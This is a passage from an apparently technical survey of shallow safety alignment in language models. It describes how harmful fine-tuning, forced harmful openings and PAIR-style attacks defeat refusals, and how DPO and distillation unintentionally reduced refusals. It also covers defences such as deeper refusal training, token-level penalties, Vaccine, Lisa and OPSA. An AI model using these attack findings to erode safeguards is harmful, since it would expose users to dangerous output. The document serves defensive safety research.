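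The assumption is much stronger than the researchers' measurements support. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of later tokens was around 0.5, not close to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the lemma limits the size of $A$ to 0.14. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 1, which holds for any softmax and so gives no information. The researchers describe the measurements as evidence for only a "soft" version of the assumption.

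The gradient at the logits pushes up the logit of the example's token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is now that token's probability. The push is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 0.02, 0.50 for one at 0.5 and 0.01 for one at 0.99. Later tokens at 0.5 therefore still receive about half as much push as a very surprising opener.

A long refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones, so the late tokens could have more total influence if all the gradients pointed in the same direction. In practice, the late tokens' gradients probably cancel out to some extent, because the later wording varies with the request. Most refusals start with the same few words, so their early gradients reinforce one another. That could explain why training still concentrates on the opening, but the proof doesn't cover this explanation.

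The proof describes how a base model learns to refuse, but similar reasoning applies to the six-step run. The chat model assigned low probability to the first tokens of harmful answers and higher probability to the later ones, so the first tokens should have the largest gradients. The first two plots from Qi and colleagues show this pattern.

### Other explanations

Safety training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from scores given to whole responses it generates. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) shows that when a model is trained to reduce harm, the gradient at each position is the covariance, over possible next tokens, between the harm expected after each token and the gradient of that token's log-probability. This covariance is zero if the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, so later positions receive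 no training signal once the opening has settled whether the response will be harmful.

This would explain why Llama 2 Chat seldom began a harmful answer but often continued one. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely generates the start of a harmful answer during training, so it gets little training in stopping partway through. Qi and colleagues had made the same point informally, adding that people who write safety demonstrations have no natural reason to write a refusal that starts in the middle of a harmful answer.

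Young notes two limits to the result. All positions share the same weights, so training on the opening can still change later predictions, although in the theory those changes are unrelated to harm. The formula also treats the measure of harm as fixed and known, whereas real training uses an imperfect model of human judgements.

Preference data may also concentrate training on the opening of a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing a preferred response from a rejected one are often in its early tokens.

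Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to position. They argue that the training signal weakens along the response because later tokens depend on longer contexts and have less influence on the rest of the text. If so, training should have little effect at a surprising token late in a response, whereas Lyu and colleagues' argument about predictability implies a large effect there. Experiments that trained models to start refusing partway through a harmful answer favour the predictability explanation.

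### Training refusals that start late

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train on such refusals. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They trained Llama 2 Chat to refuse immediately in half of the cases and, in the other half, to switch abruptly to the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

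The table gives the harmful-response rates before and after this training. The last two rows show the rates after further fine-tuning without warm-up.

| Test | Original model | With deeper refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request includes text optimised to defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
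| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The training made the model slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older model, the share of responses that the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But harmful fine-tuning still produced a model that answered most harmful requests. The researchers also had no access to the data and methods behind Llama 2 Chat's safety training, so they could only add their examples afterwards, though including them from the start might work better.

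In a retest by Bach and colleagues, the method reduced harmful responses to forced openings from 23.0% to 0.8%. Lyu and colleagues found clearer limits when they trained Llama 2 Chat on refusals that followed exactly 50 harmful tokens. The model failed to return to a refusal in 3.8% of cases when a test response started with 25 harmful tokens, and in 20.9% when it started with 100. When harmful text appeared in the middle of a refusal, the model failed in 18.4% to 34.3% of cases, depending on the length of the text.

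Their own method trains the model to recover from harmful text at the points in a refusal where it seems most likely to continue that text. This reduced the failure rate in the middle of refusals to between 2.7% and 5.9%, but it was no better for 100-token harmful openings, where the rate was 21.2%. A response counts as a failure here if it has no standard refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so these rates aren't comparable with the GPT-4 ratings in the table.

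### Penalising changes to the first tokens

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning loss itself so that the first five tokens can't move far from the original model's predictions. For each training response, Qi and colleagues minimise

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{p(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $p(y_t)$ is the current model's probability for the response's token at position $t$, given the request and earlier tokens, and $p_0(y_t)$ is the original model's. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the penalty limits change at position $t$.

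In effect, the method multiplies the ordinary gradient at each position by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \ln\frac{p(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right)$$

The weight is 1 when training begins and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 1 nat, the weights are 0.76, 0.24 and 0.95 respectively. Training therefore soon loses most of its effect on tokens two to five but continues almost normally on later tokens.

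With this penalty, the 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 Chat's harmful-response rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The protection came from the stronger settings at the start. With a setting of 0.1 throughout, Llama's rate reached 86.2%. A setting of 2 throughout kept it at 0.5% but reduced performance on new tasks, slightly for database queries and severely for maths. After training on maths problems, the model solved 2.1% of the test questions, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% with the stronger settings only at the start.

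Warm-up contributed to these results. With the penalty but no warm-up, the harmful-response rate was 29.1% after training on the harmful examples, because the first updates weakened the model's refusals before the penalty took effect. For harmless data, the importance of warm-up depended on the task. After training on dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.8% with warm-up alone but 23.1% with the penalty alone, so warm-up provided nearly all of the protection. After training on database queries, either measure alone was enough, with a rate of 3.3% for warm-up and 2.0% for the penalty.

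The penalty did less well when Wang and colleagues tested it on newer models, using training sets in which 10% of the examples were harmful. With maths problems as the other 90%, it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's harmful-response rate on the HarmBench test set only from 94.5% to 80.0%. The model's maths accuracy was 56.0%, slightly below its level before fine-tuning and far below the 81.7% it reached without the penalty. On another test set, StrongREJECT, the same model's rate fell from 71.3% to 10.9%, so the apparent protection depended heavily on which requests were tested. The effect also varied between models, with the HarmBench rate falling from 87.0% to 78.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.0% to 42.5% for Gemma 2 9B.

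Wang and colleagues compared the penalty with their own method, which protects the 50 refusal-related tokens at every position. Their method lowered the HarmBench rates to 29.5% for Qwen, 0% for Llama and 14.5% for Gemma, with maths accuracy close to or above that of ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods differ in both which tokens they protect and how they protect them, so the comparison doesn't show that the five-token limit was the penalty's weakness. That limit would still matter for a model whose refusal or compliance is determined later in the response.

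## Two experiments with safety data: one where loss gave a warning, one where training on refusals backfired

Qi and colleagues did not report the loss on refusals as Llama 2 Chat stopped refusing. But Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, each trained a model on safety demonstrations, fine-tuned it on data that included harmful examples, and tracked its loss on the original demonstrations. The loss rose as the model became more harmful, so it would have given a warning.

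In a later experiment, researchers trained three chat models on safe responses written by a stronger model, and in the main runs all three gave more harmful responses afterwards. The models' loss on safe responses like these probably fell during training, but the researchers published no loss curves.

### Loss on the original demonstrations

*Vaccine* and *Lisa* address a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The data may include harmful examples, and a company can't easily find them all.

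Both papers start with the base version of Llama 2 7B. The researchers trained it on harmful requests paired with safe responses from the BeaverTails dataset. They then fine-tuned it as a customer might, to label film reviews as positive or negative, but replaced some of the reviews with harmful requests and harmful answers. They used a classifier to evaluate the model's responses to harmful requests that were not in its training data.

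The table shows results for ordinary fine-tuning, with 1,000 customer examples in *Vaccine* and 5,000 in *Lisa*.

| Harmful share of customer data | Harmful responses, *Vaccine* | Review accuracy, *Vaccine* | Harmful responses, *Lisa* | Review accuracy, *Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 94.2% | 34.6% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 94.8% | 49.1% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 94.4% | 51.6% | 95.0% |
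| 20% | 60.0% | 94.2% | 52.5% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on the reviews hardly changed, so a company that checked only the customer's task would have noticed nothing. Loss on the safety demonstrations was more informative, because in both papers it rose with the harmful share of the data. The papers plot these losses without listing their values, so it is hard to compare the size of the rise with the change in behaviour. In *Lisa*, most of the damage came from the first 5% of harmful examples, so a useful alarm would have to respond to a small share of harmful data.

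*Vaccine* also plots the loss during a run in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The run lasted 4,000 updates, or 20 passes through the data, and the loss began to rise after about 1,500. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may have started to learn the harmful pattern then. But they measured harmful responses only at the end of fine-tuning, so the curve doesn't show whether the loss rose before or after the model's behaviour changed. They also tracked how far the model's internal representations of the demonstrations moved from their starting values. This distance began to climb at about 1,000 updates, which suggests that the model was changing before the loss rose.

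In *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues alternated between training on safety demonstrations and training on customer data. When 900 of every 1,000 updates used safety demonstrations, the harmful-response rate was 37.3%. When only 100 did, the rate was 48.4%, and the loss on the demonstrations rose sharply during training. Here too, higher loss accompanied more harmful responses.

The Lisa method adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their values at the last switch. With 100 safety updates in every 1,000, this limited the rise in loss and reduced the harmful-response rate from 49.0% to 40.2%. The benefit may not last under longer training. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a harmful dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate from near zero to almost 100% within 20 passes. Lisa and several other defences delayed the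 decline in safety but did not stop it, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task generally improved.

### Why the rise was easy to see

*Vaccine* tested loss under favourable conditions because the model had almost memorised the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 demonstrations for 50 passes and chose settings that would bring the loss close to zero.

Vaccine reports exact losses for several versions of its defence, which has the same name as the paper. The defence disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to give safe responses despite the disturbance. For the version with the weakest disturbance, which is closest to ordinary training, loss on the safety demonstrations rose from 0.0040 to 0.0437 during customer fine-tuning.

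If these figures are average losses per token in nats, as is standard, the loss rose by about 0.040 nats. The large change in the worked example raised the loss by almost the same amount, but that was an increase of only 20% because the loss began at 0.198. Here the loss began so low that a similar rise made it eleven times higher.

A low starting loss also leaves little room for better predictions later in the refusal to hide the rise, as they did in the worked example. If the mean loss is 0.0040, predicting every token perfectly would lower it by only 0.0040. If an individual demonstration has a mean loss that low and is no longer than 173 tokens, greedy decoding is guaranteed to reproduce it.

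But this applies only to demonstrations the model has memorised. In *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues continued training one model on safety demonstrations alone, with no customer data. It still gave harmful responses to 34.0% of unseen harmful requests, despite near-zero loss on the training examples. Demonstrations the model hasn't seen would be a fairer test of how it handles new requests, but their loss would start higher, so a small rise would be harder to notice.

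The final losses in *Vaccine* also didn't reliably indicate which version was safer. Two versions had the same harmful-response rate, 54.4%, with losses of 0.0437 and 0.0075. Among the four of six versions that ended with a loss below 0.01, the one with the highest loss, 0.0089, had the lowest harmful-response rate, 44.2%. The versions had received different safety training, so their losses may not be directly comparable. A rise in loss during a single run is better evidence of a safety problem than a difference in loss between two versions.

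Stock refusals can be especially easy to fit. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* describes training a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal. Within about 100 updates, the model reproduced the refusal almost perfectly, even for requests held out from training. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence about as quickly, so fitting the refusal didn't require it to learn why a particular request was harmful.

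Refusals learned this way may not last. In the same paper, Mistral 7B gave harmful responses to 23.9% of test requests after training on blunt refusals, and to 86.5% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Training on more varied responses that explained the harm gave better protection, but the rate still rose from 10.5% to 70.1% after the further fine-tuning.

The wording of the demonstrations also affects the loss before any safety training. On a small batch of harmful requests, the initial loss was 6.74 for the fixed refusal and 1.23 for the varied responses. Both figures come from the same model, so the gap cannot be due to a change in how often it refused. A developer who changes the demonstrations therefore needs a new baseline loss.

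### A lower loss and more harmful responses

In one of the comparisons in *Vaccine*, however, the model that gave more harmful responses had a lower loss on the safety demonstrations. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on film reviews without giving it any safety training first. The model gave harmful responses to 34.2% of test requests when the data contained no harmful examples, and to 81.0% when 5% of the examples were harmful.

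According to the researchers, the reviews had taught the model to answer in single words. Asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the classifier counted as harmless. The harmful examples taught it to write full sentences again. Safe responses are also full sentences, so the model became better at predicting them even as it gave more harmful answers.

In this experiment, lower loss on safety demonstrations accompanied more harmful responses. The one-word answers were mostly useless rather than deliberate refusals, though, so the result doesn't show a loss of refusals. It also compares separately trained models, not checkpoints from one run. It does show that general improvements in predicting text can outweigh whatever a harmful model loses in predicting safe responses.

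Few recent studies report both the loss on safety demonstrations and the refusal rate during fine-tuning, though Wang and colleagues came close by tracking refusal-related tokens.

### Learning from a stronger model's responses

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' refusals in several languages. Chat models often refuse less reliably outside English, especially in languages with little training text. They used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave harmful responses to 3.1% of the test requests.

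They collected the teacher's responses to 28,190 prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Bengali and Hindi. They then trained three chat models to predict those responses, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning of about 0.5% of each model's weights.

The test set had 3,150 prompts in four languages that had appeared in training (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) and six that had not (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese). GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). The table gives the share labelled unsafe.

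| Model | Before training | After training on all teacher responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6%. Llama's small increase was not statistically significant. Its main change was a fall in safe responses from 77.3% to an average of 73.4%, as more responses became invalid.

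Gemma's rate still rose, to 19.8%, when the researchers trained all of its weights instead of only a small part of the model. Larger models also got worse. Llama 2 13B Chat went from 3.2% to 11.6%, Gemma 3 12B from 4.8% to 11.6%, and Qwen3 14B from 6.9% to 7.7%.

These figures rely on GPT-4o's judgement. In a sample of 300 responses, GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe, while human raters labelled 136 unsafe. The choice between scoring harmfulness and scoring compliance also matters, since *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the two scores can move in opposite directions. Neither issue seems likely to explain an increase as large as Gemma's.

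Zhang and colleagues held back 5% of the data to check the loss and tried training for one to five passes. They report that the loss on the held-back data levelled off or began to rise after two passes, so they used two. This suggests that the loss fell until about then, but they published no curves or values to confirm it. If so, they stopped training when the models best predicted the teacher's responses, even though the models were less safe than before training.

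### Why the training backfired

A failure to carry refusals over to unfamiliar languages can explain only part of the increase, because Gemma also became more harmful in English, one of the training languages. The overall averages imply that its rate of harmful responses in English rose from about 3% to about 17%, give or take about a point for rounding. The rate rose by 14.0 to 18.6 percentage points in every group of languages the researchers compared, none of which included English.

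Language mattered more for Qwen. Its harmful-response rate rose by 6.1 points in the group of languages with the least available training text (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and by less than 2 points in the other groups. In Swahili and Javanese, invalid responses fell by about 10 points and unsafe ones rose by about the same amount. Qwen had become better at writing in those languages but not at refusing in them. Llama gave slightly fewer harmful responses in both languages.

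A larger problem was that many of the teacher's responses were not simple refusals. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" responses, which were technically safe but discussed the harmful subject in some depth. The remaining 9.7% fit neither category and could include harmful or irrelevant answers.

When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, the teacher discussed his road building and efforts to reduce unemployment but stressed that these could not be separated from his crimes. After training, Gemma 2 2B answered the same prompt by listing ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism. It had apparently learned to discuss the subject, but not to frame it as carefully as the teacher did.

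Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and roughly halved Gemma's final rate. The test languages stayed the same, so the change in responses must have made the difference. This doesn't prove that the boundary responses were the sole cause, because the researchers also removed the 9.7% classified as neither, and the training set became much smaller.

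Zhang and colleagues propose two further causes. Training may have amplified the teacher's own occasional failures, though they did not test this directly. The other cause, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages abilities a model already has. As evidence, they cite lower scores on a set of maths problems. Llama's score, for example, fell from 70.4% to 62.6%.

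The run with simple refusals weakens that argument. Llama's maths score fell even further, to 61.5%, while its harmful-response rate improved to 5.9%. Forgetting may still have affected safety, but losing maths ability did not reliably go along with losing refusals.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about the effect of averaging loss over tokens. Averaging could explain why the loss failed to reveal the problem, but it can't by itself explain why the models became more harmful. To find out whether averaging hid a change at the start of refusals, the researchers would need losses for individual tokens, preferably in each test language. Even those might not help with the boundary responses, because if a demonstration itself discusses a harmful subject, a model can predict its opening well without being likely to refuse.

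### Training on the model's own responses

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed both the training text and the way they scored it. They did so because the ordinary loss gives no extra weight to the early tokens that determine whether a model complies.

Their method, OPSA, starts by having the model respond to a request. A frozen copy of the same model receives the request along with an extra instruction, which tells it to refuse if the request is harmful and to help if it is harmless. At every position in the first model's response, training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. For a request $x$, the basic objective is to minimise

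$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c,x,y_{<t}) \parallel p_S(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $p_S$ is the model in training, $p_T$ is the frozen copy, $c$ is the extra instruction and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The main experiments also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with equal weight.

Unlike training on a written refusal, this also covers what should come after an opening such as "Sure". At that point, the frozen copy may give higher probability to words that turn the response back into a refusal.

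Fu and colleagues compared the two sets of probabilities on 500 responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The probabilities diverged most in the first 10 tokens, and the divergence had declined by about the 30th. It was especially large at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", so training naturally concentrates there.

The instruction has to be strong enough to change the frozen copy's behaviour. The researchers generated 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned a harmful response into a safe one. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher success rates led to fewer harmful responses after training.

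The main comparison used five reasoning models and prompts from the SafeChain dataset. One set of models learned from SafeChain's original responses, which a larger outside model had written. Another set learned from fixed responses that each model had generated itself when instructed to refuse harmful requests. This second method is called ThinkSafe. Both sets were trained with the ordinary next-token loss. The table gives the average harmful-response rate on three test sets.

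| Model | Before training | Outside model's responses | Fixed responses from the model itself | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

Training on the outside model's responses made Qwen3 8B more harmful, as o1-mini's responses had done in the multilingual study. The other four models, which had all started with higher harmful-response rates, became less harmful. Imitating another model may be riskier when the student already refuses fairly well, although five models are too few to establish that.

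Training each model on fixed responses it had written itself produced most of the improvement over training on the outside model's responses. OPSA reduced the harmful-response rate by a further 4.7 points on average, though the rate rose slightly for Qwen3 8B. Average scores on reasoning tasks were 3.0 points higher with OPSA than with the fixed responses. Refusals of harmless requests fell by 2.9 points on average, but for Qwen3 1.7B they rose from 4.6% to 11.9%.

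OPSA trains on newly generated responses, but it also replaces the loss on a single correct token with a comparison of all the next-token probabilities. Either change could have helped, so the results don't isolate the benefit of the new responses. The harmfulness figures also depend on Llama Guard, the same classifier that filtered the fixed responses.

OPSA did particularly well when an attacker forced the model's response to start with harmful text. For R1-Distill 1.5B, the rate of harmful responses to this attack was 14.3% with the fixed responses and 3.6% with OPSA. For Qwen3 1.7B, it fell from 3.8% to zero. OPSA was less reliable against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's earlier answers. Three of the five models, including Qwen3 8B, were more vulnerable to PAIR with OPSA than with the fixed responses.

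## Preference training that lowered its loss and halved refusals

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which gives a model responses to imitate, preference training gives it two responses to the same request and teaches it to favour one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used a popular form of preference training to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more harmful requests. The training loss fell, but so did the refusal rate, from 74.4% to 33.4%. The per-token loss on refusals, which is separate from the training loss, rose.

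### A loss that depends only on the gap

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simpler alternative to RLHF. Each training example consists of a request, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The loss on one example is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p(y^+)}{p(y^-)} - \ln\frac{p_0(y^+)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

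Here $p$ is the probability the current model gives a whole response, $p_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The expression in square brackets is how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has grown since training began. It starts at zero, where the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, and the loss falls as the gap grows.

The gap also grows when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In the invented example below, the preferred response opens with "I" and the rejected one with "Sorry". Both responses refuse, while opening with "Sure" leads to compliance. The calculation ignores the rest of each response and sets $\beta$ to 0.1.

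| Model | "I" (preferred) | "Sorry" (rejected) | "Sure" | DPO loss | Next-token loss on "I" | Refusals when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Intended result | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.628 | 0.22 | 95% |
| Both refusals suppressed | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.604 | 2.41 | 10% |

The model that complies 90% of the time has the lowest DPO loss, because it makes "I" nine times as likely as "Sorry". In the intended result, "I" is only about five times as likely. The next-token loss on "I", however, distinguishes the two outcomes.

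*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can reduce the DPO loss regardless of the preferred response's probability. If both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, report an example from GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, while the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6.

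Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the preference loss falls but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The DPO loss can also fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one, because the loss measures change relative to the original model. Suppose the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses starts at −5, making the rejected response far more likely, and training narrows it to −1. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that training can stall while the gap is still negative, because the gradient weakens as the gap approaches zero.

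### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a simple setting, with one request and one-word answers. The request asked whether the model would make a particular statement. After brief supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, they trained each model on the request with DPO for 100 updates. They made ten runs, each with a different request, and discarded any in which the loss rose at some point.

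The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two points in training, averaged over the remaining runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
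| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another form of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

The largest fall in probability was harmless, because Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability to the same word in lowercase or with a space in front, which count as separate tokens. The answer's meaning changed only when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

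Even then, the change could be brief. When the researchers trained OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" gained 0.40 on average in the first five updates. By the 25th update, a form of "no" had gained 0.90 and the model was answering in the negative again. Without the initial supervised fine-tuning, OLMo showed no notable shift towards "Yes".

### Where the lost probability goes

A model computes each token's logit by multiplying two vectors. One is the hidden vector $h$, which represents the text so far, and the other is a fixed-length vector $W_z$ for the candidate token $z$. The log-probability gap between two one-word answers is therefore $(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) \cdot h$, and the quickest way to widen it is to move $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. That changes the logit of every other token $z$ in proportion to

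$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

Suppose each token's vector has just two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" be (−1, 0) and "Never" be (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), which points partly towards agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 3 from "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but "Yes" also rises by 2 relative to "No".

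Training the model to prefer "No" to "Yes" gives the direction (−2, 0) instead. "Never" then gains even more than "No", so "No" could still lose probability, but that probability would go to another negative answer.

Real token vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues found the same kind of geometry. In all six cases in the table, the difference between the two words' vectors lay mostly at right angles to the preferred word's vector. In Gemma 2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training could therefore widen the gap between the two words while doing little to favour "No" over unrelated words.

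For longer responses, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) explains the fall in terms of gradients. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO update moves the weights along $g^+ - g^-$, so the preferred response becomes less likely when

$$g^+ \cdot g^- > \lVert g^+ \rVert^2$$

Two refusals with similar wording are likely to have similar gradients, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. We can't tell from this similarity which responses will become more likely instead. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output moves probability mainly to the model's most likely output. In a model that usually refuses, that would probably be another refusal, so this effect alone doesn't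 explain a shift to compliance.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used 435 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench dataset, 85% for training and 15% for testing. They trained two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, each on pairs of its own responses. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and broke ties with a reward model, which scores the quality of responses.

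Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Training on those pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

One pass through the data, about a dozen updates, reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. The drops on the test requests were similar. Because the models refused less even on the requests they were trained on, the drop was not simply a failure to generalize to new requests.

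One request was for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Llama declined and offered other help in both of its original responses. After training, it wrote the email.

The training data included nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so the drop in refusals was not a deliberate trade-off. Large updates may have contributed, because the researchers chose the largest of five learning rates that still reduced the loss. They don't claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that developers have used it successfully to train many models.

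### A score for similar pairs

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. In the full theory, each pair of positions has its own coefficient, but the researchers simplified the formula by setting them all to 1 after finding that over 69% were positive on average.

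To test the score on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of its preferred responses fell, except in the lowest-scoring groups, where it rose. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording of two responses differs, did not predict the falls. Two responses can therefore be worded quite differently and still cause displacement.

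Longer rejected responses tend to have higher CHES scores, so for the safety data the researchers replaced each sum in the score with an average over the response's tokens. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals generally scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also reduced refusals.

### Filtering pairs or adding next-token loss

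Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The second kept all the pairs but added an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response, which directly trains the model to make that response more likely. They also trained on pairs of human-labelled responses from various models, with one refusal and one non-refusal in each pair.

The table shows how much the total log-probability of the preferred responses changed, averaged over three runs.

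| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 2B IT | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | fell sharply |
| DPO with next-token loss | +28.6 | +20.2 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 | rose by more than with next-token loss |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | did not fall |

Filtering left only about 18 pairs, so part of the benefit may have come from training less. That could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

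A simpler filter might work nearly as well. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, so a developer could keep only those pairs. The researchers did not report testing this.

### Watching the preferred responses

The damage in this experiment was visible in the log-likelihood of the preferred responses, though not in the DPO loss, and it would have remained visible after averaging over tokens. Llama's fall of 48.1 nats, spread over a 100-token response, would raise the per-token loss by 0.48 nats, about 12 times the rise in the worked example when the probability of "I" fell from 0.98 to 0.02.

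Here, a developer would have missed the change in behaviour only if they watched the preference loss alone, whereas in the worked example they could miss it even while watching the loss on refusals. But the researchers reported the change in log-probability over the whole run, so their figures don't show whether the log-probability fell before the refusal rate did. The average also includes some preferred responses that were not refusals.

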